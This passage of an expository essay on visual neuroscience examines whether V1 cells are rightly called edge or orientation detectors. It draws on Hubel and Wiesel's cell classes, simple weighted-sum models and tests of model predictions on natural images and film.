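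One cell with an excitatory centre shows why this layout matters. A spot 1 degree wide in the centre of its field produced weak firing. A 1-by-8-degree slit of light produced strong firing when vertical and none when horizontal, although the horizontal slit also covered the centre. A spot 8 degrees across, large enough to cover the whole field, had no effect either.

The standard model of such a cell, later called a simple cell, explains all four results. It multiplies the light at each point of the field by a weight, adds up the products, and takes the positive part of the sum:

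response = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where x is the light at a point and w is the weight there. A negative sum counts as zero because a cell cannot fire fewer than no impulses. Suppose the field has nine points, in three rows of three, and that each row has the weights −1, 2, −1. Light of strength 1 then gives the following results.

| Stimulus | Response in the model | Response of the cat's cell |
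|---|---|---|
| Spot on the centre point | 2 | Weak |
| Vertical slit through the centre | 6 | Strong |
| Horizontal slit through the centre | 0 | None |
| Light over the whole field | 0 | None |

The horizontal slit fails because it gains 2 from the centre and loses 1 on each side.

The same model shows how little a firing rate reveals about the stimulus. For this, one row of three points is enough.

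| Light at the three points | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Faint bar (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Brighter bar (0, 2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Strong bar (0, 4, 0) | 8 | 8 |
| Strong edge (0, 4, 4) | 8 − 4 | 4 |
| Uniform light (4, 4, 4) | −4 + 8 − 4 | 0 |
| Dark bar on a light ground (4, 0, 4) | −4 − 4 | 0 |

When a bar and an edge have the same strength, the bar produces twice the response, so an experimenter who compares them will correctly report that the cell responds best to a bar. But the strong edge produces twice the response of the faint bar and the same response as the brighter bar. Because the firing rate depends on both the shape and the strength of the stimulus, nobody could tell from a response of 4 alone whether the cat was looking at a bar or an edge.

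### Complex and hypercomplex cells

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel classified 233 of 303 cells as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell had to have distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light had to add up within each region, and the two kinds of region had to oppose each other. The map of these regions also had to predict, at least roughly, the cell's responses to still or moving spots of other shapes.

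Complex cells failed the last test, and many had no map at all, because small spots either had no effect or produced the same mixed response throughout the field. Ringach (2004) notes that Hubel and Wiesel defined these cells by exclusion. They were all as sensitive as simple cells to the angle of a line or edge, but much less sensitive to its exact position. In one example, a tilt of 5 to 10 degrees greatly weakened the response. Another cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere within a region 16 degrees long. It fired when the light came on if the bright side was on the left, and when the light went off if the bright side was on the right. It responded poorly or not at all to slits, perhaps because a slit has two edges with opposite effects.

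In 1965 Hubel and Wiesel added a third class, the hypercomplex cells, which respond best to a line of limited length. They found these first in the visual areas next to V1 and only later in V1. In an example that Mollon reproduced, the best length was about three degrees, and a longer bar weakened the response. Mollon also described a "higher-order" type that responded to a narrow tongue pushed into the field in either of two perpendicular directions.

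| Class | Does a map made with small spots predict the response to a bar? | What happens when the bar shifts sideways within the field? | What happens when the bar becomes longer than the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes | The response falls sharply | Little further change |
| Complex | No | The response stays about the same | Little further change |
| Hypercomplex | Depends on the cell | Depends on the cell | The response falls, sometimes to nothing |

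The 1962 totals are somewhat uncertain. Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, because mapping every field took too long, and they acknowledged that some of these might have turned out to be complex.

The best stimulus was harder to find for complex cells. With no map of the receptive field to work from, Hubel and Wiesel had to try one shape after another, including curved objects and more complicated patterns. They warned that this could lead them to overestimate or underestimate how complex the best stimulus was. One cell responded only weakly to a dark bar from the projector, and not at all to anything else on the screen. But it fired strongly when they put a black object, such as a piece of tape, against the brightly lit screen. They thought that scattered light from the projector had reduced the contrast of the dark bars. Without the tape, they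 might have judged the cell nearly unresponsive.

### A hierarchy of sums

Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each class of cell gets its properties by adding up input from selected cells at the level below. Signals from the eye reach V1 through the lateral geniculate body, whose cells have round fields like those of the retina. If several of these cells have excitatory centres along a straight line and all excite the same cortical cell, a slit of light along that line will cover every centre at once. The cortical cell will therefore be a simple cell, with a long excitatory centre flanked by inhibition from the outer parts of the round fields.

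A complex cell would receive signals from simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions. For example, three simple cells could have the weights −1, 2, −1 centred on the second, third and fourth points in a row of five. If negative sums count as zero, a bar of strength 1 on any of those three points gives a response of 2 in one simple cell and 0 in the other two. A complex cell that adds up the three responses gets 2 whichever of the three points the bar is on, and 0 from uniform light. If negative sums were kept, a bar on the middle point would give −1 + 2 − 1 = 0.

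Hubel and Wiesel found it interesting that the complex cell would be less selective than the cells that feed it. It responds to a line at a particular angle regardless of the line's exact position, which is the kind of invariance that Lettvin's group looked for when naming frog fibres. Hypercomplex cells, which respond best to lines of limited length, would form the next level, and other researchers later extended the series to cells for whole objects.

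The evidence for the scheme was indirect. Hubel and Wiesel could not record from a cortical cell and all the cells that fed it, and they wrote that their wiring diagrams "should not be interpreted literally". They relied on the properties of the receptive fields and on anatomy, especially the finding that cells preferring the same angle lie together in columns running down through the cortex. In rhesus monkeys, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) could definitely identify only 25 of 272 cells as simple. They thought the true share was higher, because simple cells seemed to be mostly small and hard to isolate, and because some electrodes had stopped short of the layers where these cells are most common.

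By 1977 Mollon considered the classification still useful but the hierarchy no longer tenable. One difficulty was that Dreher, another physiologist, had found cells that behaved like simple cells in every way except that long lines weakened their response. Sensitivity to line length therefore did not arise only at a stage after complex cells. Hubel accepted this in his Nobel lecture and preferred the names "simple end-stopped" and "complex end-stopped". He also thought that complex cells in the monkey might skip the simple-cell stage. He said the subject of cell types had become "rather a jungle", partly because people used "simple" and "complex" differently and partly because the categories had no clean boundaries.

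### How the cells became detectors

In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel used "edge" as the name of a stimulus. It meant two areas of different brightness whose dividing line fell exactly on the boundary between the excitatory and inhibitory parts of a receptive field. Their table of complex cells has entries such as "activated by edge" and "activated by slit". They used the word "detector" only when comparing the cat with the frog, to report that they had found none of the "convex edge detectors" that Lettvin's group had described.

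Textbook writers brought the two vocabularies together. Mollon's chapter, for example, lists Barlow's fly detectors and the cells of the cat's cortex together as feature detectors. His account of each cell stays close to what Hubel and Wiesel had measured, so the only new claim is in the heading. Later popular accounts often used the detector label without reporting the measurements. Scientific American's *Monday Pets* invites readers to watch Hubel and Wiesel's laboratory film and notice how they map the orientation of "various edge detectors". UPI's profile *David H. Hubel* credits them with describing how the brain processes signals from the eye to generate "edge detectors".

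Such names imply that firing indicates an edge or a line, which the three-point cell's firing cannot do. Hubel objected to them in his lecture, saying of simple and complex cells that "they are no more line detectors than they are curve detectors". A cell with a small field responds to a short stretch of border at the right angle, whether the border continues straight or bends away. He gave the example of a white egg on a dark background. Cells whose fields lie wholly inside the egg do not respond, nor do cells whose fields the outline crosses at the wrong angle. The cells that respond are those that match the local direction of the outline, and none of their responses indicates anything about the egg as a whole.

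Hubel said that the cells "detect" the direction of a short line segment, but he put the verb in quotation marks. Even then, it is too strong for a single cell, because a bright line at a slightly wrong angle can make the cell fire as much as a faint line at the right one. Hubel's answer was that perceiving a line or curve presumably depends on a whole set of cells.

A set of cells can help distinguish stimuli to which one cell responds equally. Some of the cat's simple cells had just two regions, one excitatory and one inhibitory. In the three-point model, such a cell might have the weights −1, 0, 1. It gives 0 to the bar (0, 2, 0) and 4 to the edge (0, 4, 4), while the first cell gives 4 to both. A later stage that received signals from both cells could therefore tell this bar from this edge, although neither cell could properly be called a bar detector or an edge detector.

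Retellings can change the description of a cell's tuning as well as its name. The main property complex cells shared with simple cells was a preference for lines at a particular angle, but Nautilus describes complex cells as having no preferred angle and responding to any line. This would mislead readers about what the hierarchy is supposed to do, which is to keep a line's angle while discarding its position.

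### Bars or gratings

By the 1970s many vision researchers were using gratings instead of bars. The brightness of a grating usually varies across its stripes as a sine wave, and its spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle. Mollon explained that researchers first adopted gratings because they are mathematically the simplest patterns, the visual counterpart of a pure tone. Researchers then began to suspect that the visual system has separate channels for different spatial frequencies, and those recording from cats and primates found single cells tuned to particular frequencies.

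This suggested a second name for the same cells. Any image can be written as a sum of gratings of different frequencies, angles and strengths, and Fourier analysis is the procedure for finding them. Some researchers proposed that the visual system does this analysis and recognises objects from the result. If so, a cell in V1 would measure how much of one spatial frequency its part of the image contains, and its response to bars would be a by-product.

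Albrecht, De Valois and Thorell (1980) tested whether bars or gratings are the optimal stimuli for visual cortical neurons. They favored gratings, because the cells were more selective for the frequency of a grating than for the width of a bar. *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex* (De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell, 1982) gives statistics on the preferred frequencies of a large population of cells and on how narrowly they were tuned.

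The weighted-sum model makes this result less surprising. Suppose each point on a grey screen can be up to one unit lighter or darker than the grey. A light bar (0, 1, 0) gives the cell with weights −1, 2, −1 a response of 2. A grating (−1, 1, −1) gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, because its dark stripes fall where light would inhibit the cell. The same cell that "preferred" bars to edges therefore responds more to a grating than to a bar of equal contrast.

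The grating arguably has an unfair advantage, since it changes the light at three points and the bar at only one. If the sum of the squared changes has to be the same for both, the grating's lead shrinks to about 2.3 against 2. The best possible stimulus under that rule is a copy of the weights, a light stripe with a fainter dark stripe on each side, which scores about 2.4. An experiment that uses only plain bars and gratings that cover the screen cannot find this pattern.

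Tuning looks sharper with gratings than with bars because a thin bar contains many spatial frequencies, while a grating contains only one. A bar therefore partly excites cells that prefer quite different frequencies, and a grating leaves most of those cells silent. The sharper tuning doesn't show that a cell's function is to measure frequency.

If simple cells add up light in this way, measurements with one kind of stimulus should predict the response to the other. Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst, in *Spatial Summation in the Receptive Fields of Simple Cells*, designed bars and gratings to test how far the addition holds in the cat. An abstract in SciSpace's *Simple cell* describes a direct comparison in which researchers measured each receptive field's profile with thin stationary lines, then calculated the profile from the cell's tuning to gratings. The two agreed well. For these cells,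 "bar" and "spatial frequency" describe the same set of weights, so the choice between them is largely a matter of convenience.

The two names suggest different uses for the cells' signals. A bar or edge detector would help the brain trace outlines, whereas Mollon suggested that spatial-frequency channels might register the texture of a surface, or let a person attend to a whole word or to one small stroke of a letter. Comparing the cells' responses to bars and gratings cannot show which of these ways the brain uses them. It also doesn't show how well either description predicts their firing to an ordinary scene, where outlines and textures occur together and most points differ from their neighbours.

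## Bar and edge cells tested on natural images

Bars and gratings show what excites a V1 cell, but a cat looking at a hedge sees thousands of short edges, stripes and specks at once. To test whether the labels still apply in natural scenes, researchers fit a model such as the weighted sum to a cell's responses to some stimuli, then use it to predict the cell's responses to others. They can fit the model to gratings and test it on film, or fit it to one stretch of film and test it on another. The first test is harder, and it is closer to what people do when they read "edge detector" and imagine the cell at work in a real scene.

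### Explainable variance

No model can predict everything a cell does from the stimulus alone, because the cell responds a little differently each time the same film runs. The variance of the firing rate measures how much it rises and falls over the film. Some of that variance recurs on every showing, and this part is the explainable variance. The rest is noise. The fair score for a model is therefore

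share captured = variance the model predicts correctly / explainable variance.

A cell's repeatable response might have a variance of 4, with noise of variance 12 on any one showing of an image. A model of that cell might capture half of the repeatable variance. Averaging the responses over several showings reduces the noise.

| Showings averaged | Repeatable variance | Noise variance | Captured by the model | Share of total variance | Share of explainable variance |
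|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.2 | 2 | 38% | 50% |
| 100 | 4 | 0.12 | 2 | 49% | 50% |

The model is equally good in every row, but the share of the total variance it explains almost quadruples. Two papers that report 12% and 49% could therefore be describing equally good models.

David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, corrected for noise in this way with 72 V1 cells from two awake macaques. Each monkey stared at a fixed point while a film played over the cell's receptive field and the area around it, imitating what the cell would receive as the monkey's eyes moved around a natural scene. David and Gallant fitted their models to about 90% of each recording and tested them on the remaining 5 to 10 seconds, because a model with many adjustable weights can fit the noise in a recording and so look better than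 it is. Few researchers tested models on separate data at the time, and David and Gallant thought many published models performed worse than claimed.

They compared a linear model with a Fourier power model. The linear model is the weighted sum, extended to cover the last fifth of a second of film. The Fourier power model computes how much of each spatial frequency and angle a frame contains, discarding the positions of the light and dark stripes, and then takes a weighted sum of those amounts. The second model should suit complex cells, which respond to a line at the right angle wherever it falls in the field.

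The linear model predicted more of the total variance than the Fourier power model for one cell (29% versus 14%) but less for another (3% versus 37%).

| | Linear model | Fourier power model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the measured response | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Share of total variance | 13% | 19% |
| Share of explainable variance | 21% | 40% |

The last row covers only the 49 cells with the most data. It also corrects for the inaccurate weights that a short recording gives, which make even a model of the right form predict badly. David and Gallant refitted each model to 5%, 10%, 25% and 60% of the data, saw how the predictions improved, and extrapolated to an endless recording. For one cell this raised the share from 18% to 25%. The 40% is an estimate of what the model could do with unlimited data, and it still leaves 60% of the repeatable response to film unexplained.

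### From gratings to film

In *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons* (2004), David, Vinje and Gallant recorded from V1 in awake macaques while showing them a rapid sequence of gratings and film with natural statistics. They fitted the same kind of model to the responses to each, then used both models to predict responses to new film. The model fitted to film was more than twice as accurate on average, and it did better in more than three quarters of the cells.

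The two versions differed mainly in inhibition. With film, inhibition was often stronger late in the response, and its tuning changed more than that of excitation. These differences accounted for the whole gap in accuracy. So the gratings had shown fairly well what excited each cell, which is all that a label taken from the preferred stimulus describes, but they were a poor guide to what inhibited it.

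Other early tests gave similar results. *Modeling Complex Cells in an Awake Macaque during Natural Image Viewing* (Vinje and Gallant, 1997) used the energy model, the standard account of complex cells. The model computes two weighted sums of the image, one with weights suited to a bar and the other with weights suited to an edge at the same angle, then squares the sums and adds them. In three cells, its predictions for simulated natural viewing had correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 with the responses. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance explained, which was between 12% and 35%.

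Olshausen's lecture *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, based on a 2004 chapter written with David Field, includes results from cats. Olshausen and his colleagues mapped each cell's receptive field with a rapidly changing artificial pattern, then used the map to predict the cell's responses to films, including *The Big Lebowski*. The correlations between predicted and actual responses ran from about 0.03 to 0.79, and most were below 0.5. Their model left out a standard step that scales a cell's response according to its neighbours' activity, so a fuller version might have predicted the responses better.

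### How Olshausen and Field reached 85%

Olshausen and Field used results like these to estimate how much physiologists understood about V1. They multiplied the share of cells that had been properly studied by the share of those cells' responses that models could explain.

They argued that an electrode lowered into the cortex picks up some cells more readily than others. Experimenters miss perhaps 5 to 10% of cells because the cells' impulses are too small to detect, and another 5 to 10% because the cells do not seem to respond to visual stimuli. They miss 50 to 60% because the cells fire too rarely for anyone to notice them or wait for them. These add up to between 60 and 80%. Olshausen allowed for some overlap and called it generous to say that physiologists had adequately sampled 40% of V1 cells.

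The largest of these losses depends on the average firing rate of V1 cells. Olshausen considered exponential distributions of firing rates, in which most cells fire rarely and a few fire a lot, with averages of one and four impulses a second. An experimenter who overlooks every cell that fires less than once a second would miss 63% of cells if the average is one, but only 22% if it is four.

Olshausen estimated that models explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the sampled cells' responses to natural scenes. Since only about 40% of V1 cells had been sampled, the models account for 12 to 16% of V1's function by this estimate, leaving about 85% unexplained.

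This calculation counts cells that nobody has recorded as cells that no model can explain. If the rarely firing cells were as predictable as the rest, the explained share would be 30 to 40%, leaving about 65% unexplained, but they could also be less predictable. Olshausen and Field's number is better read as a measure of how much is unknown than as a failure rate for the standard model, and they presented it as an argument for recording from more cells with richer stimuli.

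The complaint about stimuli is harder to answer by recording for longer. Even an 8-by-8-pixel image patch with 64 levels of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible forms, more than 10¹⁰⁰. Bars and gratings cover a tiny part of that space, and so do photographs, but photographs resemble what the animal's eyes receive.

Olshausen also cited evidence that much of a V1 cell's activity comes from inside the cortex. In one layer, less than 5% of the excitatory connections come from the lateral geniculate body, the relay from the eye. A 1996 study found that the ongoing activity of the surrounding population could account for 80% of the variation in a single cell's responses. The explainable-variance score excludes any of this activity that does not repeat each time the film is shown. That is reasonable when judging a model of how the cell responds to the stimulus, but even a model that scored 100% would not account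 for everything the cell does.

### Rust and Movshon's defence of artificial stimuli

Rust and Movshon also wanted to judge models by natural scenes, but they rejected the idea that bars and gratings had misled physiologists. In their view, the tests with film footage had used an old model with well-known faults.

By 2005, physiologists had found at least five things missing from the weighted-sum and energy models:

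- Many cells need more than one or two sets of weights.
- Several gain controls turn responses up or down according to the brightness, contrast and timing of the stimulus.
- A cell's sensitivity depends on the contrast it has met recently.
- Stimuli outside the receptive field can suppress the response.
- Real impulses do not follow the simple random process that the models assume.

Researchers had discovered all of these mechanisms with artificial stimuli rather than natural ones. Rust and Movshon combined them into a "new standard model" and said that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that it could not capture. If so, a model might score low on film only because it omitted mechanisms that gratings had already revealed. The 2004 results from David, Vinje and Gallant are consistent with this, since the inhibition that mattered so much on film resembles effects that physiologists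 had studied with simpler stimuli.

The correlations between the parts of a photograph also make it hard to fit a model. Suppose a cell responds only to light at point A, and the brightness of a neighbouring point B has a correlation of 0.8 with that of A in photographs. If a researcher averages the images that came just before an impulse, A will get a weight of 1 and B a false weight of 0.8. The researcher can remove the false weight by correcting for the known correlation if the cell simply adds up light, but if the cell does something more complicated, the researcher must first assume what that is. Random artificial patterns avoid this problem because the brightness of each point is uncorrelated with that of the others.

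Rust and Movshon's best argument is that a cell's responses to film can show that a model is incomplete but not what it lacks. If a model that includes every known mechanism still predicts those responses badly, the physiologist will have to go back to artificial stimuli to find out why.

They acknowledged that no one could yet fit the whole of the new standard model to a single cell. The whole model had therefore not been tested, which weakens their claim that nobody had seen it fail. Olshausen and Field could reply that a model nobody can fit does not show that V1 is understood.

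I think Rust and Movshon had the better argument about method in V1, where the aim was to find mechanisms. But someone told only that a cell is a "vertical edge detector" will predict its response to a street scene badly, whether the mechanisms the label leaves out are new or have been known for thirty years.

Both sides at least agreed on prediction as the test. Olshausen, Gallant, Rust and five others wrote a review the same year, *Do we know what the early visual system does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005).

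### Networks trained on natural images and film

Since then, researchers have used artificial neural networks to model V1 cells. A network can learn gain controls and suppression from the recordings without anyone specifying them, which removes some of the difficulty that Rust and Movshon described. *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017) trained networks on V1 responses to natural images. For 15% of the cells, the predictions came within 10% of the theoretical limit. The researchers then worked backwards through the network to find the image features that made these cells fire. Some cells preferred a Gabor pattern, a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges. Others preferred a spot with a contrasting surround, and still others more complicated features.

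Tang and colleagues reported more direct evidence of complicated preferences in *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (2018). They used two-photon imaging, which makes active cells glow under a microscope, to record many cells at once rather than picking out those with large impulses. In the upper layers of V1 in awake macaques, a large percentage of cells responded more strongly to corners, junctions and curves than to the lines and edges that make them up. Hubel and Wiesel's bars could not have revealed this. But the stimuli were still artificial patterns, so the experiment added to the list of features V1 cells might prefer without showing how the cells respond to ordinary scenes.

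Tests on wider image sets support the finding. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compared networks that used Gabor patterns in their first stage with ones that used more complex shapes. The networks with complex shapes predicted the activity of macaque V1 cells much better, and the improvement was larger for cells that earlier tests had found to be selective for complex patterns.

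In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most* (2019), Walker and colleagues also used a trained network to generate the image it predicted would drive each cell most strongly, then showed these images to mice. The images had complex features that looked strikingly different from Gabor patterns, and they drove the cells significantly better than the control stimuli did. This is good evidence that a bar was not the best stimulus for those cells. But, as in the macaque work with generated images, it doesn't show how often other stimuli make the cells fire.

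Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a large network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice watching natural videos. The network could then predict responses to kinds of stimuli that were not in its training data, including moving dots and noise patterns. The 2004 test did the reverse, fitting models to gratings and testing them on film, where they did poorly. Perhaps film engages more of a cell's mechanisms than gratings do, so a model fitted to film captures more of them. The comparison is only rough, though, because the 2025 network was far larger and the animals were mice.

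These networks are too big to serve as descriptions of a cell, but smaller ones may be enough. *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex* describes "minimodels", small networks fitted to one cell at a time, which predicted responses as well as the best large models. The earlier model had 320 filters in its second layer, whereas the minimodels needed an average of 32 for mouse cells and only 7 for monkey cells. Each of these filters combines simpler ones, so seven is not the number of bars a cell responds to. Still, the result suggests that an accurate description of a monkey V1 cell could be fairly short, though longer than a label such as "vertical edge".

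A description of a cell may also need to include what reduces its firing. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Franke and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings from macaque V1 and V4 with digital twins. Many cells had a raised baseline firing rate, which one visual feature increased and a different one decreased.

In the simplest weighted-sum model, a cell with no input is silent, so no stimulus can make it fire less than it does at rest. If the cell with weights −1, 2, −1 has a baseline of 5, a bar (0, 1, 0) raises its firing to 7, and light on the two side points (1, 0, 1) lowers it to 3. A later stage of the brain could use the drop as well as the rise. In this model, the suppressing pattern is the exciting one with light and dark exchanged, so either can be worked out from the other. In the macaque cells, the exciting and suppressing patterns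 were distinct features, so a name based on the preferred stimulus would leave out the suppressing one.

### Is "orientation selective" right?

The claim that many V1 cells prefer lines at a particular angle has held up well in tests with natural images. When David and Gallant fitted the Fourier power model to film, one cell preferred vertical stripes, and another preferred horizontal stripes under both models. Neither finding required showing the cell a grating. Wang and colleagues found that a network trained only on film also predicted mouse cells' orientation tuning in tests with artificial patterns.

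In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) worked out which features of natural images 26 complex cells in cats responded to, without assuming that the features would be stripes. In 17 of the cells they found two features, both close to Gabor patterns, with similar angles and spatial frequencies but stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The energy model assumes such a pair. For ten more cells, they used gratings to choose the Gabor patterns, and these closely resembled the features found with natural images.

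However, the choice of model matters a great deal. When David and Gallant fitted the linear model to the cell that preferred vertical stripes, they found no clear preference for any angle. A researcher with only that model might have concluded that the cell loses its orientation tuning in natural scenes.

Natural scenes also rarely contain just one orientation, as a grating does. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) makes this point and instead uses moving textures with a controlled range of orientations. These textures keep much of the control that Rust and Movshon wanted but are closer to what an eye receives. The paper reported that the broader stimuli improved both the neurons' representation of what the animal saw and the animal's perception.

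The label "orientation selective" has lasted partly because it describes only how a cell's response changes with angle and leaves open what else affects the cell. Even the cells that Tang and colleagues found to prefer corners could be selective for the angles of the lines that form those corners. The label would be wrong for V1 as a whole, since some cells there prefer a spot with a surround. If Olshausen and Field were right about sampling, the label is also based on a minority of cells.

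### Is "edge detector" right?

An edge detector should respond more to an edge than to other patterns that contain the same stripes, but the energy model does not. The model computes two weighted sums of its input, squares them and adds the results. With weights of −1, 2, −1 and −1, 0, 1, a bar (0, 2, 0) gives sums of 4 and 0, so the response is 16 + 0 = 16. An edge of about (0, 2.83, 2.83) gives 2.83 for both sums, so the response is 8 + 8 = 16. If complex cells worked exactly like this, their firing would indicate contrast at a certain angle, but not whether an edge caused it.

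Felsen and colleagues found that real complex cells signal their preferred features in natural images somewhat better than the energy model does. They paired each natural image with a random one that had the same overall contrast and the same amount of the cell's preferred feature. The energy model predicts equal responses to the two. In 14 complex cells, however, firing increased more steeply with the amount of the feature in natural images, which made it easier to tell from the firing whether the feature was present.

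Felsen and colleagues then tested which property of natural images was responsible for the cells' extra sensitivity. Each of the gratings that make up an image has a strength and a phase, which is the position of its light and dark stripes. At a sharp edge, gratings of many frequencies line up. When the researchers kept the natural phases and randomised the strengths, the edges remained visible and the cells kept their extra sensitivity. When they kept the natural strengths and randomised the phases, the images became blurry clouds and the extra sensitivity was no longer significant. This is the best evidence for using the word "edge" to describe these cells.

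The results of Felsen and colleagues don't show that the cells detect edges in the stronger sense. They counted the feature as present when its contrast was above 0.04 and as absent when it was below 0.007, which left out the intermediate cases that would be hardest for a detector. They also measured the amount of a Gabor pattern in each image and didn't mark the edges of objects. And they excluded cells that fired less than once a second, the kind of selection that worried Olshausen and Field.

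*Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* compared responses to artificial textures, which had many of the statistics of natural ones, with responses to noise that had the same average orientations and spatial frequencies but scrambled phases. On average, V1 cells fired equally to both, while cells in V2, the next visual area, fired more to the textures. The V1 result may be compatible with Felsen's, since the average V1 rate includes simple cells, which showed no effect in Felsen's experiment either, and since textures such as bark have fewer long, clean contours than scenes with objects. But it is a reason not to assume that every V1 cell responds more strongly to natural structure.

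Stimulation around the receptive field makes cells more selective in natural scenes. In a 2002 experiment that Olshausen cites, Vinje and Gallant showed film to macaque V1 cells, first confined to the receptive field and then extending well beyond it. With the larger film, each impulse carried on average 1.85 times as much information about the stimulus. Pecka, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes*, found that in mice, natural surroundings sharpen selectivity only if the animal has had normal visual experience after its eyes opened. A bar on a blank screen can therefore make a cell seem less selective than it is in a full scene, as happened with some of the retinal cells discussed earlier.

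Greater selectivity should reduce false alarms, but only if the cell becomes more selective for edges. To measure its precision, somebody would have to mark the edges in a large set of natural scenes and check how often the cell's firing coincided with one at the right angle. They would also have to decide what counts as an edge. Olshausen argued that images are caused by surfaces reflecting light, and a small patch of an image may look much the same whether it contains the border of an object, a shadow or a painted stripe. A V1 cell with a small field will often be unable to distinguish them. "Sensitive to edges at a particular angle" seems a fair name for many complex cells, but nobody has shown enough to justify calling them "edge detectors".

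### Is "simple or complex" right?

The names "simple" and "complex" mark a real difference between cells, but they make it look sharper than it is. Physiologists often classify a cell by showing it a drifting grating. A simple cell's firing rises and falls as each stripe passes, while a complex cell fires more steadily. They divide the size of this fluctuation by the average response and usually call a cell simple if the ratio is above 1. In a 1991 review reproduced in Olshausen's lecture, this test agreed with Hubel and Wiesel's older criteria for nearly all cells. The exceptions had ratios near 1, and the reviewers thought that some cells might not fit clearly into either class under any test.

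Felsen and colleagues drew their line at a ratio of 0.6, because cells between 0.6 and 1 had clear maps like those of simple cells. Moving the line to 1 would have changed the class of five cells. The extra sensitivity to natural images was lower in cells with higher ratios, which suggests a continuum. David and Gallant's results on film also suggest one. Of their 72 cells, the Fourier power model did significantly better for 31 and the linear model for 11, while neither did significantly better for the other 30. Some of those 30 may have been intermediate cells, and for others there may have been too little data to tell.

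A cell's position on this continuum can also depend on the stimulus. In *Adaptation of the simple or complex nature of V1 receptive fields to visual statistics*, Fournier and colleagues (2011) recorded from inside single V1 cells to measure both the input each cell received and its impulses. They mapped each cell with sparse noise (a few spots at a time), dense noise (random spots filling the whole screen) and flashed Gabor patterns. The same receptive field looked more like a simple cell's with dense noise and more like a complex cell's with the other two. Two laboratories could therefore classify the same cell differently just because they used different patterns.

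Fournier and colleagues calculated how much the simple-like and complex-like parts of each cell's receptive field contributed to its actual response. The balance stayed about the same for all three stimuli, even though the fields themselves changed. The cells seemed to adjust their receptive fields to keep that balance steady. None of the three stimuli was a natural scene, so the experiment doesn't show how simple-like or complex-like the same cells would be when tested with natural film.

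The distinction between simple and complex cells still helps to predict how a cell will respond to natural images. Felsen and colleagues tested 14 simple cells the same way as the complex cells and found no extra sensitivity to features in natural images. The difference remained significant when they moved the boundary between the classes to 1. Hubel and Wiesel had defined the classes using spots and bars, and had no reason to expect this difference. Reporting a number for each cell, such as the ratio from the grating test, along with the stimulus used, would keep that information without forcing intermediate cells into either class.

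## Why a preferred stimulus does not settle what a cell is for

Even a perfect account of how a V1 cell responds to natural scenes would leave open what the rest of the brain does with its firing. The name "edge detector" suggests an answer, and the reasoning behind it usually goes like this:

1. The cell responds best to edges.
2. A cell's job is to signal whatever it responds to best.
3. So the cell's job is to signal edges.

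Experimenters can check the first premise by trying more stimuli. The second is a common assumption. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) wrote in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* that ever since Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper, people had generally assumed that cells preferring bars and edges serve to detect the boundaries of objects. They doubted this partly because boundaries are rare in images, while most V1 cells prefer bars and edges. That argument is weak, since a brain might well devote many cells to something rare but important. Their better reason is that the same cells also respond, less vigorously, to textures and gradual changes in light. If the cells' job is to signal edges, this weaker firing is only error, but it might carry useful information about something else.

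### A network trained on shading

One way to test the second premise is to look inside a system whose job is already known. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, built an artificial neural network that computed the curvature of a surface from its shading. At any point, a smooth surface bends most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. A drinks can, for example, bends most around its middle and not at all along its length. The network had to output both amounts of bending, called the principal curvatures, and the direction of the greater one.

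The 1987 chapter describes the network's training set of 2,000 images of matte, parabolic surfaces, which varied in curvature, position and the direction of the light. The light always came from above, because a dent lit from above can look the same as a bump lit from below. The researchers left out sharp boundaries, so shading was the only clue.

The network had 122 input units with round receptive fields like those of retinal cells, and 24 output units for the answer. Between them were 27 "hidden" units, whose weights started as small random numbers. After each image, a procedure called back-propagation changed the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the correct answer. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and the network also did well on new images.

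Most of the hidden units developed receptive fields like those of simple cells. The output units behaved like some complex cells when Sejnowski and Lehky tested them with bars of light. They preferred one angle, responded evenly across their receptive fields and fired less when the bar was too long. A physiologist who tested the network only with bars might well have concluded that it was built to find edges.

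The hidden units' connections to the output showed what each unit contributed. One group mainly affected the outputs for the direction of greatest curvature, and another mainly affected those that distinguished convex surfaces from concave ones. A few units with round receptive fields seemed to carry information about the ratio of the two curvatures. The same three types appeared each time the researchers trained the network from new random weights.

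This doesn't show that V1 cells work out shape from shading, because the researchers trained the network to do that and supplied the retina-like inputs. But the second premise is a general claim about what cells are for, so one clear counterexample shows that it isn't always true. The task is also realistic for cells that each respond to a small patch of the image. *Curvature Fields from Shading Fields* describes a later model that estimates curvature separately within each receptive field, without a precise estimate of the lighting. V1 cells might help find both edges and curves, in which case it would be a mistake to look for a single function.

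### Projective fields

A neuron's receptive field describes what affects the cell. Lehky and Sejnowski used the term "projective field" for the connections through which the cell affects later neurons.

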